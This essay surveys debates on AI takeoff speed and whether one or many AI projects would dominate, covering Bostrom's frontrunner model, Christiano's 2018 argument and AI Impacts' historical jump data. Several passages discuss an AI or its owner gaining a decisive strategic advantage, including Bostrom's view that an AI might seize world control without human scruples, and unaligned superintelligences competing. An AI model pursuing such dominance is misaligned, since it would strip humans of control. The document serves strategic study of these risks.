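# Continuous AI Takeoff and the Expectation of Many Comparable AI Systems

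## What do takeoff, continuity and polarity mean, and what was assumed before 2018?

Artificial intelligence may one day become powerful enough to determine the world's future, acting either for the people who run it or for itself. Researchers who take that possibility seriously disagree about whether there will then be one such system or several, a question they call polarity. The world would be unipolar if one system or project held far more power than any other at that time, and multipolar if several held comparable power.

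According to Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, there will probably be many powerful actors if powerful AI arrives gradually and only one if it arrives suddenly. With many, ordinary political and economic competition would determine the outcome, and there would be plenty of chances to influence it but "no real locus of control". With one, whoever has the first such AI would control the whole process, and the technical work on making it safe would have to be ready beforehand because there would be no trial run.

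People often link the speed of AI progress to the number of winners. In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano and the research group AI Impacts argued that AI would become powerful steadily, without a sudden jump. Many readers concluded that several comparably capable systems would exist before any one of them could dominate the world. Whether this follows depends partly on facts about AI and partly on a few terms that writers define differently.

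### Takeoff, decisive advantage, singleton

In a note for AI Impacts, Daniel Kokotajlo describes a takeoff as AI going from "a small source of influence in the world to an overwhelming one". He adds that the criteria for a takeoff having happened are generally ambiguous, so estimates of its length in months may be ambiguous too.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead, technological or otherwise, large enough to allow complete world domination. A firm with 90% of a market does not have one, and neither does a country with the best army if its neighbours can still deter conquest. The definition leaves open whether any AI could give anyone such a lead. *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, an essay on the argument that the United States must beat China to powerful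 AI, treats that possibility as a premise that needs its own defence.

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and territory. Examples would include a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a sufficiently powerful machine, or even a moral code that everyone finds it in their interest to follow and enforce. Because a shared moral code would qualify, a multipolar world can become a singleton by agreement, without conquest.

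An actor with a decisive advantage does not have to use it. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, and Bostrom suggests in *Superintelligence* that it may have had a decisive military advantage or been able to get one. The country did not launch a preventive war. In 1946 it proposed handing nuclear technology to an international agency under the United Nations, but Stalin refused. Bostrom doubts that an AI would be so restrained, since it need not share the risk aversion and moral scruples that hold back human governments.

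### Three meanings of "slow"

Someone who calls a takeoff slow may mean that it contains no jump, that progress happens at a modest rate, or that powerful AI is many years away. Each of these claims can be true while the others are false.

Progress is continuous when each system is only somewhat better than the best one before it. A discontinuity is a single advance equal to many years of progress at the previous rate. Continuous progress can be slow or fast. An ability that improves by 2.3 per cent every day never jumps, but after a year it is about four thousand times greater.

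*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, which attempts to sort the main positions into a table, lists the economist Robin Hanson as expecting no discontinuity around human-level AI, but growth with a doubling time of weeks to months. World output today takes about twenty-five years to double. Hanson therefore expects a continuous takeoff with faster growth than any in economic history.

Takeoff speed is also distinct from how soon powerful AI arrives. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that the safest future is one in which powerful AI comes soon and then develops gradually (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI with human-like breadth). Part of its argument is that a slow, continuous takeoff is more likely if AI comes soon than if it comes late. For a problem of given difficulty, a gradual takeoff can also bring powerful AI sooner,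 because weaker AI systems speed up research before the strong ones exist.

Jumps in capability, the rate of progress and calendar time affect the number of rivals in different ways. A jump can put the project that makes it out of competitors' reach in one step. A high rate of progress makes each month of lead a larger lead in capability, even if progress is smooth. More calendar time lets competitors raise money, hire people and copy what works. Showing that there will be no jump does not settle how fast progress will be or how much time competitors will have.

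### Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2008

An early and influential version of the dispute was a 2008 blog debate between Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). By Astral Codex Ten's account, Hanson expected AI to change the world much as farming and industry did. In that pattern, many people invent and improve technologies that others then build on (gears, then steam engines, then railways), and afterwards nobody can name the day industrialisation happened. Yudkowsky expected that once researchers had built something human-like, more computing power and the AI's own contributions would carry it far beyond any human within a few hours to a few years. His main reason was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems. He argued that when gains feed back into the system producing them, the process should either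 fizzle or explode, and that it would take an oddly exact law of diminishing returns to keep it steady.

Polarity depended on how much one project could do alone. In Yudkowsky's scenario, a small group makes the breakthrough and its system pulls away from everyone. Hanson doubted that a single project could quickly match the capacity of the entire world. *Superintelligence 6*, a post from an online reading group on Bostrom's book, records that he repeated this objection when he reviewed the book. He expected many participants because he thought growth would be spread over a whole economy, not because he thought it would be slow, and he forecast doublings every few weeks or months. He also thought the first such AIs would be uploaded human brains, which now looks wrong because machine learning has moved far faster than brain uploading. Whether gains stay with one project or spread does not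 depend on that detail.

### Bostrom's frontrunner

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* set out the standard account of the link between takeoff speed and polarity. He measures takeoff from the point when a machine matches the ability of an ordinary adult with access to the information and tools of a developed country, to the point when it reaches "strong superintelligence", vastly beyond the combined intellect of humanity. He classifies takeoffs by how long this takes and judges, for each class, whether two projects would go through takeoff at the same time.

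| Takeoff | Bostrom's interval | Two or more projects in takeoff at once? |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | "minutes, hours, or days" | "highly unlikely" |
| Moderate | "months or years" | "could easily go either way" |
| Slow | "decades or centuries" | "highly likely" |

The boundaries shift slightly in the next chapter, where he discusses rivals. Fast takeoffs there can last "weeks", and slow ones begin at "many years". But he still defines the categories by duration, without referring to a jump.

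Bostrom's own model has no jump in capability either, as the system passes through every intermediate level. The rate at which a system's intelligence *I* improves is the effort applied to it (which he calls optimization power) divided by the difficulty of improving it (recalcitrance). If outside effort is a constant *c* and difficulty falls in proportion to 1/*I*, then d*I*/d*t* = *cI*, which is exponential growth, and Bostrom sets the doubling time at 18 months. He then assumes that the system starts contributing effort equal to its own intelligence at the crossover, the point where *I* = *c* and it contributes as much as everybody outside. From there d*I*/d*t* = (*c* + *I*)*I*. The next doubling takes 7.5 months instead of 18, and a thousandfold gain takes just under 18 months. At 18 months the formula gives infinite intelligence, though physical limits would intervene before then. Bostrom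 offers this only as an illustration, and the result depends heavily on the assumption that difficulty falls as intelligence rises.

Bostrom measures a takeoff's duration from human parity, so his "slow" differs from the "slow" of the later debate. Christiano's 2018 definition requires that world output double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within one year. Much of that growth could come from systems that are still below human level in important ways, before the takeoff begins by Bostrom's measure. A takeoff can therefore be slow by Christiano's definition and moderate, or conceivably fast, by Bostrom's, so Bostrom's conclusion about slow takeoffs does not carry over to Christiano's.

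The argument about rivals compares the length of the takeoff with the lead time, which is how much later the next project reaches the same capability. Bostrom estimated lead times from six races between the United States and the Soviet Union. His figures, which he calls very approximate, are 49 months for the fission bomb, 36 for the fusion bomb, 4 for launching a satellite, 1 for launching a human, 4 for the intercontinental missile and 60 for missiles with several independently aimed warheads. He concludes that gaps of a few months to a few years are typical of strategically important technologies. A fast takeoff is shorter than even the one-month gap, so the leader would finish before the follower began, but a takeoff lasting decades is much longer than even the five-year gap.

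There are only six cases. Three of the gaps are under five months, all in rocketry, and the other three are three years or more, so an average would describe none of them. Bostrom thinks mathematical inventions may be a closer match for AI because they need no new factories, but the public record of such inventions can mislead. Cryptographers working for the British government had the main ideas of public-key cryptography in the early 1970s, before academics published them in 1976 and 1978, and outsiders did not know they were behind. Large software projects might be a closer match still, but he found their lags hard to measure because software is released in stages.

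He also says a lead can shrink because followers copy the leader, spy on it, or learn from its success that the thing can be done. He expects this effect to weaken once a follower is too far behind to use what the leader knows. An AI project might also leak less than a human one, because software has no disgruntled employees for a competitor to hire.

The table covers only which projects are in takeoff at the same time, but Bostrom says the key question is how many finish takeoff close enough together that none has a decisive strategic advantage. In his example, takeoff lasts one year and the leader starts six months before the next project, so the two overlap for half a year. Each project takes nine months to go from human level to the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence. The leader therefore finishes in month 12, while the follower does not reach even the crossover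 until month 15.

Bostrom concludes that the leader would have a decisive advantage and could disable its competitor. His numbers are invented, and he more or less assumes that a strong superintelligence could act on the world within months, which his conclusion requires. But he is right that two projects can go through a takeoff together and still finish far apart if progress speeds up towards the end. The popular version of his view, in which a slower takeoff simply means more winners, leaves this out.

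### Objections in 2014

Some readers doubted the argument from the start. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 7* (2014), the reading group's session on decisive advantage, Katja Grace pointed out that before the crossover most of the improvement in a system comes, by definition, from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast. If she is right, the leader cannot gain much of a lead during the long first stretch of Bostrom's example, and whether it gains a decisive advantage depends on the last stretch.

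*Superintelligence 6* questions whether a real project would reach the crossover quickly, using Google as the example. If Google made its search engine 10 per cent faster to use, and its staff spent 0.5 per cent of their working hours searching, the company would save only 0.05 per cent of its working time, which is negligible feedback. A project has to produce most of what it needs to improve itself before this feedback becomes the main source of its progress, and few organisations come close to that.

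A comment under the same post disputes one of Bostrom's proposed causes of a sudden takeoff, that a human-level machine could improve suddenly by reading the whole internet. The commenter asked why such a machine would not have read most of it before reaching human level. Language models have since done this, training on much of the public internet while still far from human parity.

In the same discussion, another participant quoted an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need about a 10,000-fold gain in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. Christiano replied that even this gain would leave the team with a modest fraction of total output, and that a 1,000-fold gain would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. He thought an economically dominant firm was more likely to have its assets seized by force than to start seizing other people's. He considered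 one route to dominance possible but not too likely. If some narrow resource such as AI research capacity abruptly became most of what matters, a company with 0.01 per cent of the world's resources could come to hold 90 per cent.

He agreed with Bostrom on the main point, that very fast changes in capability would lead to a decisive strategic advantage, especially if they surprised most of the world. "Short of rapid changes," he wrote, "I don't see much reason to think of AI as exceptional." Elsewhere in the same comment, he described the danger as "a rapid and unexpected jump in capabilities". A change can be very fast without being a jump, but a reader who treated the two as equivalent would have taken a good argument against jumps as a good argument against a single winner.

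## What did Paul Christiano argue in 2018, and what did he say about rivals?

In 2014 Christiano had agreed that very fast changes in capability could produce a single winner. On 24 February 2018 he published *Takeoff speeds* on his blog, The Sideways View, explaining why he did not expect such abrupt change. The essay began with two pictures of how AGI might arrive. In a fast takeoff, a small group makes a breakthrough. In a slow takeoff, progress accelerates continuously, and the acceleration could spread across the broader economy "or a large firm". One company could therefore be responsible for a slow takeoff in his sense, although most readers came to picture many companies.

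Christiano also posted a link and a short summary on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers. In that post, *Arguments about fast takeoff*, he wrote that many people in AI safety strongly disagreed with him and that he did not feel he really understood their view. He told one commenter that he had written partly in the hope that someone would explain that view to him.

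### The doubling test

Christiano's test for a slow takeoff is whether world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year. He also expects similar sequences at other speeds, such as an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. Output now grows by roughly 3 per cent a year. It would have to grow by about 19 per cent a year to double in four years, and by 100 per cent to double in one.

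The test is a real prediction because the four-year and one-year intervals must not overlap. One reader first took it to be true by definition, since an economy that doubles within one year has also doubled over any four years that include that year, provided it does not shrink in the other three. World output would pass the test if it doubled between the start of 2030 and the end of 2033, and doubled again during 2034.

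That example takes only five years, and Christiano expected even a slow takeoff to be fast. He thought "merely very powerful" AI would push economic growth to perhaps 50 per cent a year, doubling output about every 20 months, before incredibly powerful AI pushed growth to 100 per cent. The gap between the two, he thought, would probably last years rather than months or decades. Several readers complained that "slow" was misleading. One proposed "moderate takeoff", because a few years is still very little time for institutions to adapt. Christiano replied that he ought to use another term if "slow" gave the wrong impression.

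He also argued that AI affects the world more, and sooner, in a slow takeoff than in a fast one, if superintelligent AI arrives on the same date in both. In a fast takeoff, the years before that date look fairly ordinary, and growth goes from 3 per cent a year to 3,000 per cent without a period at around 30 per cent. In a slow takeoff, weaker systems have already transformed the economy by that date. Yudkowsky later objected that the arrival date itself depends on how AI progress works. But Christiano was right that people who expect a slow takeoff need not think AI will matter less.

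Astral Codex Ten reports that around the time of the 2021 debates, Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

### A slightly worse system, slightly earlier

Christiano's basic argument has two premises. The first is that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one. He reasons that for most things people want to make, it is easier to work out how to make a slightly worse version. If many people are trying, and the worse version is almost as good, somebody will make that version first.

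His second premise is that the slightly worse AI would already transform the world, producing growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great as the better AI would. Together, the premises imply that AI's largest effects will come after effects that are nearly as large. The doubling test is a numerical version of this claim.

In the comments, a reader summarized the argument in terms of trade-offs, and Christiano confirmed that the summary was accurate. Developers try to make AI as useful as possible. They can give up some speed to make a system more general, or some reliability to make it cheaper. The best trade-offs available at any time form what economists call a Pareto boundary, and Christiano expects this boundary to move outwards gradually. His claim is about the best anyone can do with existing methods, so particular products can still sometimes surprise people.

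The argument depends more on the second premise. A system can be 95 per cent as good by some technical measure and have far less than 95 per cent of the effect. Yudkowsky made this his main objection when he went through the essay section by section in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a transcript of their later exchange. Christiano defends the premise by arguing that developers choose what to optimise, and will optimise for effects that people pay for. In most of the rest of the essay, he replies to reasons for thinking this will fail.

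### Chimpanzees and humans

Chimpanzees and humans are close relatives with similar brains, but only humans build nuclear power stations. If a modest change in brains made that much difference, a modest change in AI might too.

Christiano answers that evolution selected for whatever helped chimpanzees reproduce, which overlaps only a little with being good at technology, science or passing on culture. There could therefore have been simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better inventors, but evolution was not selecting for them. Reproductive fitness, which evolution optimises, changes continuously, while other traits can change very quickly. AI developers will optimise directly for usefulness, so he expects it to improve smoothly.

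He adds that if his story about evolution was reasonably likely beforehand, the gap between chimpanzees and humans cannot be strong evidence that intelligence itself is prone to jumps. Suppose someone starts with a 20 per cent chance that intelligence is prone to jumps and, if it is not, a 50 per cent chance that evolution neglected useful abilities in the way Christiano describes. Both explanations make the human leap equally likely. The leap is then at most twice as likely if intelligence is prone to jumps as if it is not, so observing it should raise the 20 per cent to no more than 33 per cent. If his story had started with only a 10 per cent chance, the figure could rise to about 70 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show that the strength of his reply depends on how plausible the story is. It does seem plausible, since natural selection presumably did not reward chimpanzees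 for engineering.

A commenter then asked about differences among humans. People of average intelligence are much worse at inventing technology than John von Neumann, the mathematician who contributed to quantum theory, computing and the atomic bomb, even though their brains are about the same size as his. Christiano said his argument still applied but was somewhat weaker, because evolution came closer to selecting for technical ability in humans than in chimpanzees.

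He also tried an analogy with running speed. He looked up half-marathon finishing times and found a standard deviation of more than 10 per cent. Treating von Neumann as four standard deviations above normal, he compared the step from an ordinary person to von Neumann with making a car go 50 per cent faster. He then found that each 50 per cent rise in the land speed record had taken something like eight years, much less than he had expected. If information technology improves ten times faster than industry, the equivalent step for AI would take about 0.8 years. Christiano admitted that this appeared to undermine his point, and said with some humour that the analogy no longer seemed very good to him.

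The analogy is loose, and he was right not to rely on it. But 0.8 years is shorter than several of the gaps in Bostrom's Cold War races. On these figures, a project a year behind the leader could be running AI equivalent to ordinary technicians while the leader ran AI equivalent to von Neumann, without any jump in progress.

### A missing insight

Another route to a jump is a key idea, or "secret sauce", without which AI is mediocre and with which it is extremely powerful. Whoever found the idea would leap ahead. Christiano replied that technology has not commonly worked this way, and that he saw no reason to expect AGI to depend on a single idea more than other inventions have. Earlier applications of AI seemed to him the closest comparison, and they had depended relatively little on key insights. He asked proponents of fast takeoff for their best historical examples so that people could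 discuss them. (Yudkowsky eventually supplied some, and AI Impacts had been collecting cases of its own.)

A commenter proposed that if the last unsolved part of self-improving AI were stuck with a bad algorithm, a better one could set off a very rapid takeoff, especially if enough computing power already existed. A new algorithm sometimes changes how steeply the required work grows with the size of the problem, for example from the square of the size to something close to proportional, and the gain on large problems can be enormous.

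Christiano asked for cases where an algorithm of this kind had made typical problems roughly a hundred times faster, and said he knew of none with significant economic impact. He wrote that his view would probably change a lot if such cases were common, and that even one would change it a bit. The commenter had come across one in their own research, but it was unpublished and probably too niche to be commercially useful. The commenter also thought such jumps were not that rare on problems few people care about, but that researchers had usually already found near-optimal methods for important problems.

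This exchange is one of the more useful in the thread because Christiano says what evidence would change his view. He expects smooth progress where many able people are competing to improve something, but the exchange suggests that progress in neglected areas can be sudden. If a crucial part of AI research were neglected, or if only one project were working on it, he would have much less reason to expect smooth progress there.

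### Universality and self-improvement

Some people think there is a threshold of generality above which a system can keep learning until it can do almost anything, while a system below it can do only what its designers prepared it for. Humans seem to be above the threshold. If weak AI were like a human with a gradually shrinking handicap, it would cross the threshold at some point, and takeoff would follow.

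Christiano rejected the comparison. If generality is extremely useful, designers will want it as early as possible and will accept a slower or more expensive system to get it. He therefore expected the first general systems to be poor and to improve from there. He suspected that people could already build universal systems in 2018, meaning systems that would keep learning on their own and reach any level of ability given enough time. He thought nobody had done so because such systems would be very slow and generality was not yet important to performance. He said that the argument for this was too complicated for the essay and that his case did not rest on it.

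Christiano gives a related answer about recursive self-improvement. He argues that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. Similarly, AI will accelerate AI research slightly, then significantly, then greatly. He sees this process as a continuation of hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising. Some people argue that weaker systems would make a few improvements and then stop, while a slightly better one would keep improving indefinitely. Christiano regards this as the universality argument again.

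Astral Codex Ten offers a guess at how Christiano would explain the mechanism. AI research uses human labour and AI labour. As the AI improves, each breakthrough needs fewer human hours, down to a thousandth of an hour before it needs none. The final step to full automation would then change little. This assumes that the small amount of human labour still needed is not a bottleneck.

If Christiano is right here, he has shown that self-improvement need not cause a discontinuity, but not that it is harmless to competition. Growth also speeds up continuously in Bostrom's model, and one project can still finish far ahead. One reader who did not see a very strong distinction between a hyperbolic curve and a jump asked Christiano whether he did. The distinction is clear to an economist fitting a trend line, but it may not matter to a company that is six months behind on the steep part of the curve.

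### Training, deployment and the earlier investor

During training, a machine-learning system can go from useless to impressive in days. Running a trained system also costs far less than training it, so its owner can run many copies at once. A project might therefore go from nothing to an enormous artificial workforce almost overnight.

Christiano thinks what matters is how much better a new system is than the one somebody could have trained six months earlier, not how fast a single training run goes. If a project can raise $X to train an AGI that could take over the world, he argues, then it was almost certainly worthwhile for someone to raise half of $X six months before and train an AGI that could "merely radically transform the world", because that investor would have made six months of absurd profits. So the weaker system should already exist by the time the stronger one is trained.

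The example works only if half the money buys a system with a large part of the effect. That is the second premise, so the example illustrates the basic argument more than it supports it. The investor must also be able to foresee the profits. In response to the suggestion that AGI might turn up as a side effect of other work, Christiano says he expects people to see it coming and invest heavily. This forecast about investors is easier to believe after several years of very large spending on AI than it was in 2018.

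He makes a similar argument about the time it takes to deploy AI. Current AI is slow to deploy because organisations have to adapt to it, while powerful AI might deploy itself quickly. He expects systems in between to take an intermediate time. Another argument is that understanding tends to "click", so that a system goes from understanding little to understanding nearly everything. He wrote that he did not yet understand this argument and was unsure whether there was anything in it.

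### What he said about rivals

No section of Christiano's essay is about how many projects would have powerful AI. The subject comes up mainly where the essay describes the fast and slow takeoff scenarios. In the fast scenario, weaker systems may have significant effects, but they are nothing compared with the real AGI, and "whoever builds AGI has a decisive strategic advantage". Christiano thought this scenario unlikely, so it is natural to read him as also rejecting the claim about strategic advantage, and to conclude that nobody gets such an advantage in a slow takeoff.

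Christiano allowed that in the slow scenario, a project twelve months ahead in AGI might get a decisive strategic advantage. But he thought the world would have accelerated so much by then that getting such a lead would be about as difficult as inventing aeroplanes thirty years before anyone else.

The comparison implies a world moving about thirty times faster than when people invented aeroplanes. If output that now doubles every 25 years sped up by the same factor, it would double every ten months, slightly faster than the one-year doubling in his test. A year's lead would then contain as much change as a lead of several decades today, so it could be decisive. The speedup would also make such a lead hard to get, but only if followers speed up as much as the leader does. If a follower can copy a new method thirty times faster than it could today, gaps that used to last years will last weeks.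 But if copying still depends on hiring people, building data centres and finding out what the leader did, gaps may last about as long as they did in the past, and a one-year lead would not be unusual compared with those in Bostrom's Cold War races.

Christiano gave no reason in the essay for thinking that lead times would shrink in proportion. He may have thought it obvious, since followers would have powerful AI of their own to help them. It is still an additional premise, because progress at the frontier could be smooth even if followers remained far behind.

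Christiano comes closest to an argument about rivals in his example of the earlier investor. If an AGI would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, he wrote, somebody could have spent less money earlier, gained a fairly large military advantage, and used it to take the later project's possessions. This is a good reason to doubt that a decisive system could appear in an otherwise ordinary world, but a poor reason to expect a balance of power, because the earlier investor ends up with that military advantage and is willing to use it. That investor also gets the absurd profits, which could pay for the next system.

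In the basic argument, someone builds a slightly worse AI first, but that could be the same company that later builds the better one. A single firm could improve its systems by a few per cent every week for five years while everyone else stayed two years behind. Each system would have a slightly worse predecessor, and weaker systems would have large economic effects before stronger ones arrived, so both premises would hold. World output could double in four years and then in one, which would pass the test even though only one project was at the frontier. The test measures total world output, which does not show who controls it.

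Other parts of Christiano's picture do make several competing projects more likely. He assumes that many people are trying to build powerful AI, that they see it coming, and that investors spend heavily on it. Under those conditions, it would be odd if one firm had no serious competition. He also thinks no single insight is decisive, which removes one way for a leader to shut rivals out. But these points don't establish whether the second project would be weeks or years behind the first, which determines whether the leader could overpower it.

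The forum summary probably encouraged readers to read more into the essay. In it, Christiano says he expects people to pursue their plans for AGI in a world where everything is already going crazy. He contrasts this with a world much like that of 2018 in which someone is about to get a decisive strategic advantage. Someone could also be about to get such an advantage in a world that is already going crazy, though the contrast makes the two look like opposites.

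### What readers took from it

In the comments, one reader argued that a slow takeoff might be worse than a fast one in some respects. In a fast takeoff, an AI that shares human values has to be capable enough to stop a hostile one from being built, with only humans in its way. In a sufficiently slow takeoff, the reader wrote, there will be "a number of competing superintelligences", and some of them will probably not be aligned, meaning that they will not have the aims people intended. The aligned systems would have to compete with dangerous ones already in use, without becoming dangerous themselves.

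One person who replied agreed that neither scenario is strictly easier. Some plans work only if takeoff is slow and others only if it is fast, and the replier doubted that either kind would do well in a messier real world. A plan that works across several simple situations deserves more trust than a collection of plans that each work in one. Nobody in this exchange asked why a slow takeoff would produce several superintelligences. The reader had qualified the claim with "sufficiently", and it may well be true of a takeoff lasting decades, as Bostrom also thought, but Christiano was talking about a takeoff lasting years.

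Christiano's scenario had features that people usually associated with a fast takeoff, such as a rapid transformation of society, so another commenter proposed splitting the dispute into two questions. The first was how much of a lead a team would need for a decisive strategic advantage, and the second was how much time people would have to solve hard alignment problems. The commenter wanted separate answers in clock time and in economic doublings, since a year may contain a small fraction of a doubling or several of them.

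The commenter imagined someone called Alice, who thinks that growth will accelerate, that large centralised AI projects will have an advantage, and that people will find it relatively easy to keep AI under control. Measured in clock time, her view is "fast" on both the lead and alignment, because everything happens quickly. Measured in doublings, it is "fast" on the lead, because the first mover has an advantage, but "slow" on alignment, because there is plenty of time relative to the pace of events. Alice could accept everything in Christiano's basic argument and still expect one winner. The person who replied agreed with separating the two questions, and with separating clock time from doublings, but did not estimate how long a decisive lead would have to be.

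Another reader listed possibilities that the essay seemed to leave out. One was that a group might get significantly ahead by keeping its information from leaking, without any jump in the underlying technology.

In the thread, Christiano used the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate as an example of the disagreement over takeoff speed, but remarked in passing that the two had "debated concentration rather than speed", so he knew these were separate subjects. He also said he expected months, rather than years, between AI that is better than humans at everything and the "singularity", which in this debate means runaway technological change. He did not think the interval mattered much for strategy, because he expected that if nobody had solved alignment, everyone would be dead before either event.

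Those months matter for whether there would be rivals, however. Bostrom measures takeoff from an earlier starting point, so Christiano's takeoff would last somewhat longer by Bostrom's measure. It would probably still be moderate, and Bostrom would not predict whether a moderate takeoff would have one contender or several.

By 2019 some people were citing Christiano for a much stronger position than the one he had written down. Kokotajlo paraphrases their view in AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* ("soft" is another word for slow). They expect growth to be continuous and spread among many projects, which will trade technology and steal it from one another. They think no project should expect a decisive advantage, because there will always be others only slightly less powerful, and coalitions will form against the leader. Kokotajlo says they often cite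 Christiano, whom he had recently heard predict a future "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster".

Trade, theft and coalitions are not part of the basic argument in the 2018 essay. They may be good reasons to expect near-peers, but each needs its own evidence. Christiano's remark is also less reassuring than it sounds because of the speed it describes. A century of industrial change would take ten years at the lower figure and one year at the higher, so a country that industrialised a few years late could by then be most of a century behind.

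## What do past technologies show about sudden jumps and single winners?

Since 2015, AI Impacts had been collecting the kind of historical examples that Christiano asked for. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* came out on 23 February 2018, the day before his essay. AI Impacts' researchers agreed with him that jumps are rare, and they also said how jumps relate to single winners, which he had left open.

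AI Impacts judged that a single technological advance is rarely worth more than about ten years of earlier progress. It had verified around five such jumps and knew of several other likely ones. The documented cases were nuclear weapons, high-temperature superconductors, rocket cars and somewhat faster aeroplanes, and it considered only nuclear weapons arguably very important. It examined eleven arguments that AGI would be an exception and found none convincing, but still considered the question open.

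They wrote that a discontinuity on the way to AGI would make it easier for one party to gain a decisive strategic advantage, and that such an advantage "arguably" requires a large discontinuity. It followed that planning for a single winner mattered only to the extent that a discontinuity was likely. No other text from 2018 states as plainly the inference that gradual progress would lead to several contenders, but the researchers gave no argument for it.

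Elsewhere on the same page they gave a reason to doubt it. If AI systems speed up AI research, each step might be only a little faster than the last, which is not strictly a discontinuity. But they conceded that if growth became fast enough soon enough, it would be "much like a discontinuity from our perspective". They did not expect this to happen, because feedback loops are common but very rarely come to dominate the world. That forecast is about the speed of growth, so it could be wrong even if progress has no jumps.

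### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains how the researchers measured the size of a jump. They chose a metric, worked out how fast it had been improving, and calculated how long the old rate would have taken to produce the new result. Suppose the record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. An invention that reaches 800 units now brings 100 years of progress in five years, so the jump is 95 years. They called a jump large if it was at least 100 years, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to stand well outside it.

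By April 2020, AI Impacts had examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, from bridge spans to chess programs. The project's regularly updated main page, *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), lists 88 jumps of more than ten years of progress, including 39 of more than 100 years. Those 88 jumps came from 63 events, because one event can show up in several trends. Only ten events produced a jump that was both large and robust.

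| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | about 2,100 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | The same | about 1,300 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of a man-made object | about 230 |
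| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | about 350 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per unit of weight | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Highest temperature of a superconductor | 140 |

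Grace's account in *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020) shows that most of these jumps gave no one much power over others. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it never filled its cargo holds and lost money for years. The first transatlantic telegraph cable worked for about a month. The Paris Gun could shell Paris from 75 miles away, but its payload was small and it was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. Only the bomb and the missile seem capable of giving their owners a decisive advantage.

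The researchers gathered about ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a cash bounty, and searching Google Images for abrupt graphs. They then favoured trends that looked likely to contain a jump and had usable data, so the sample was not random. Twelve of the 38 trends they studied, or 32 per cent, contained a large robust jump, and they treat that share as a loose upper bound for technology in general. The average trend had about one such jump per thousand years, which would give a 2 per cent chance in any twenty-year period. This figure should be used with care, since most of the jumps came after 1800, when progress was faster and records were better.

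Grace concluded that jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not that common. On average, large robust jumps accounted for about 14 per cent of the progress in a trend.

The jumps were also concentrated in trends that measured product features. Sixteen trends measured features that are good to have but are not the product's whole purpose, such as the size of ships. These averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22 trends. Six trends came closer to measuring what a product is for, such as how much cotton one worker could clean in a day. They had two jumps in total, neither of them large. Six is a small number, but the pattern fits Christiano's view that progress is smoother where people directly optimise for the thing measured.

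Neither of the two AI trends had a jump equal to ten years of progress. One was the strength of chess programs from 1984 to 2018, and the other was the error rate in an image-recognition contest that AlexNet, an influential neural network, won in 2012. The second finding is weak because the contest had only two earlier years of results for comparison.

### The bomb and the American monopoly

Over about a thousand years, the best explosives went from half as powerful as TNT to about twice as powerful, weight for weight. The first nuclear weapons were around 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* equates this jump to about seven thousand years of progress at the earlier rate, and to over three thousand even with a different extrapolation of the trend.

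The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, 49 months after the first American test by Bostrom's count. A jump of seven thousand years over the old trend in explosives therefore gave the United States a lead of about four years. The lead was so much shorter than the jump because it depended on how long another country needed to make plutonium and build a bomb, once it knew that one would work and had spies inside the American project.

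The size of a technological jump is a poor guide to how far behind the next project is. The intercontinental missile was a jump equal to about five hundred years of progress at the earlier rate, yet Bostrom puts the leader only four months ahead. The longest lead he lists was for multiple-warhead missiles, which refined a weapon that both sides already had.

The four-year US nuclear monopoly could have been long enough to dominate the world. Bostrom stresses that the United States chose not to try, but it also had very few bombs. By one tally that AI Impacts cites, it had built nine by the end of its 1946 tests and set off five, leaving four. At roughly 20 kilotons each, those four had the explosive power of about 80,000 tons of TNT. Germany had fought on through well over a million tons of Allied bombs.

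The early nuclear bombs were also expensive. AI Impacts estimates that the first nine cost about $111,000 per ton of TNT equivalent, in 2014 dollars, including the cost of the Manhattan Project. One more bomb would have cost about $16,800 per ton, and TNT itself cost about $10,500. This comparison favors TNT because it sets a finished nuclear weapon against raw explosive. In *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* (2015), Grace added that one aircraft could deliver a nuclear bomb, while the equivalent in small bombs needed many aircraft and crews, which appeared to cost much more than the bombs themselves. Value for money may therefore have jumped if delivery costs are included.

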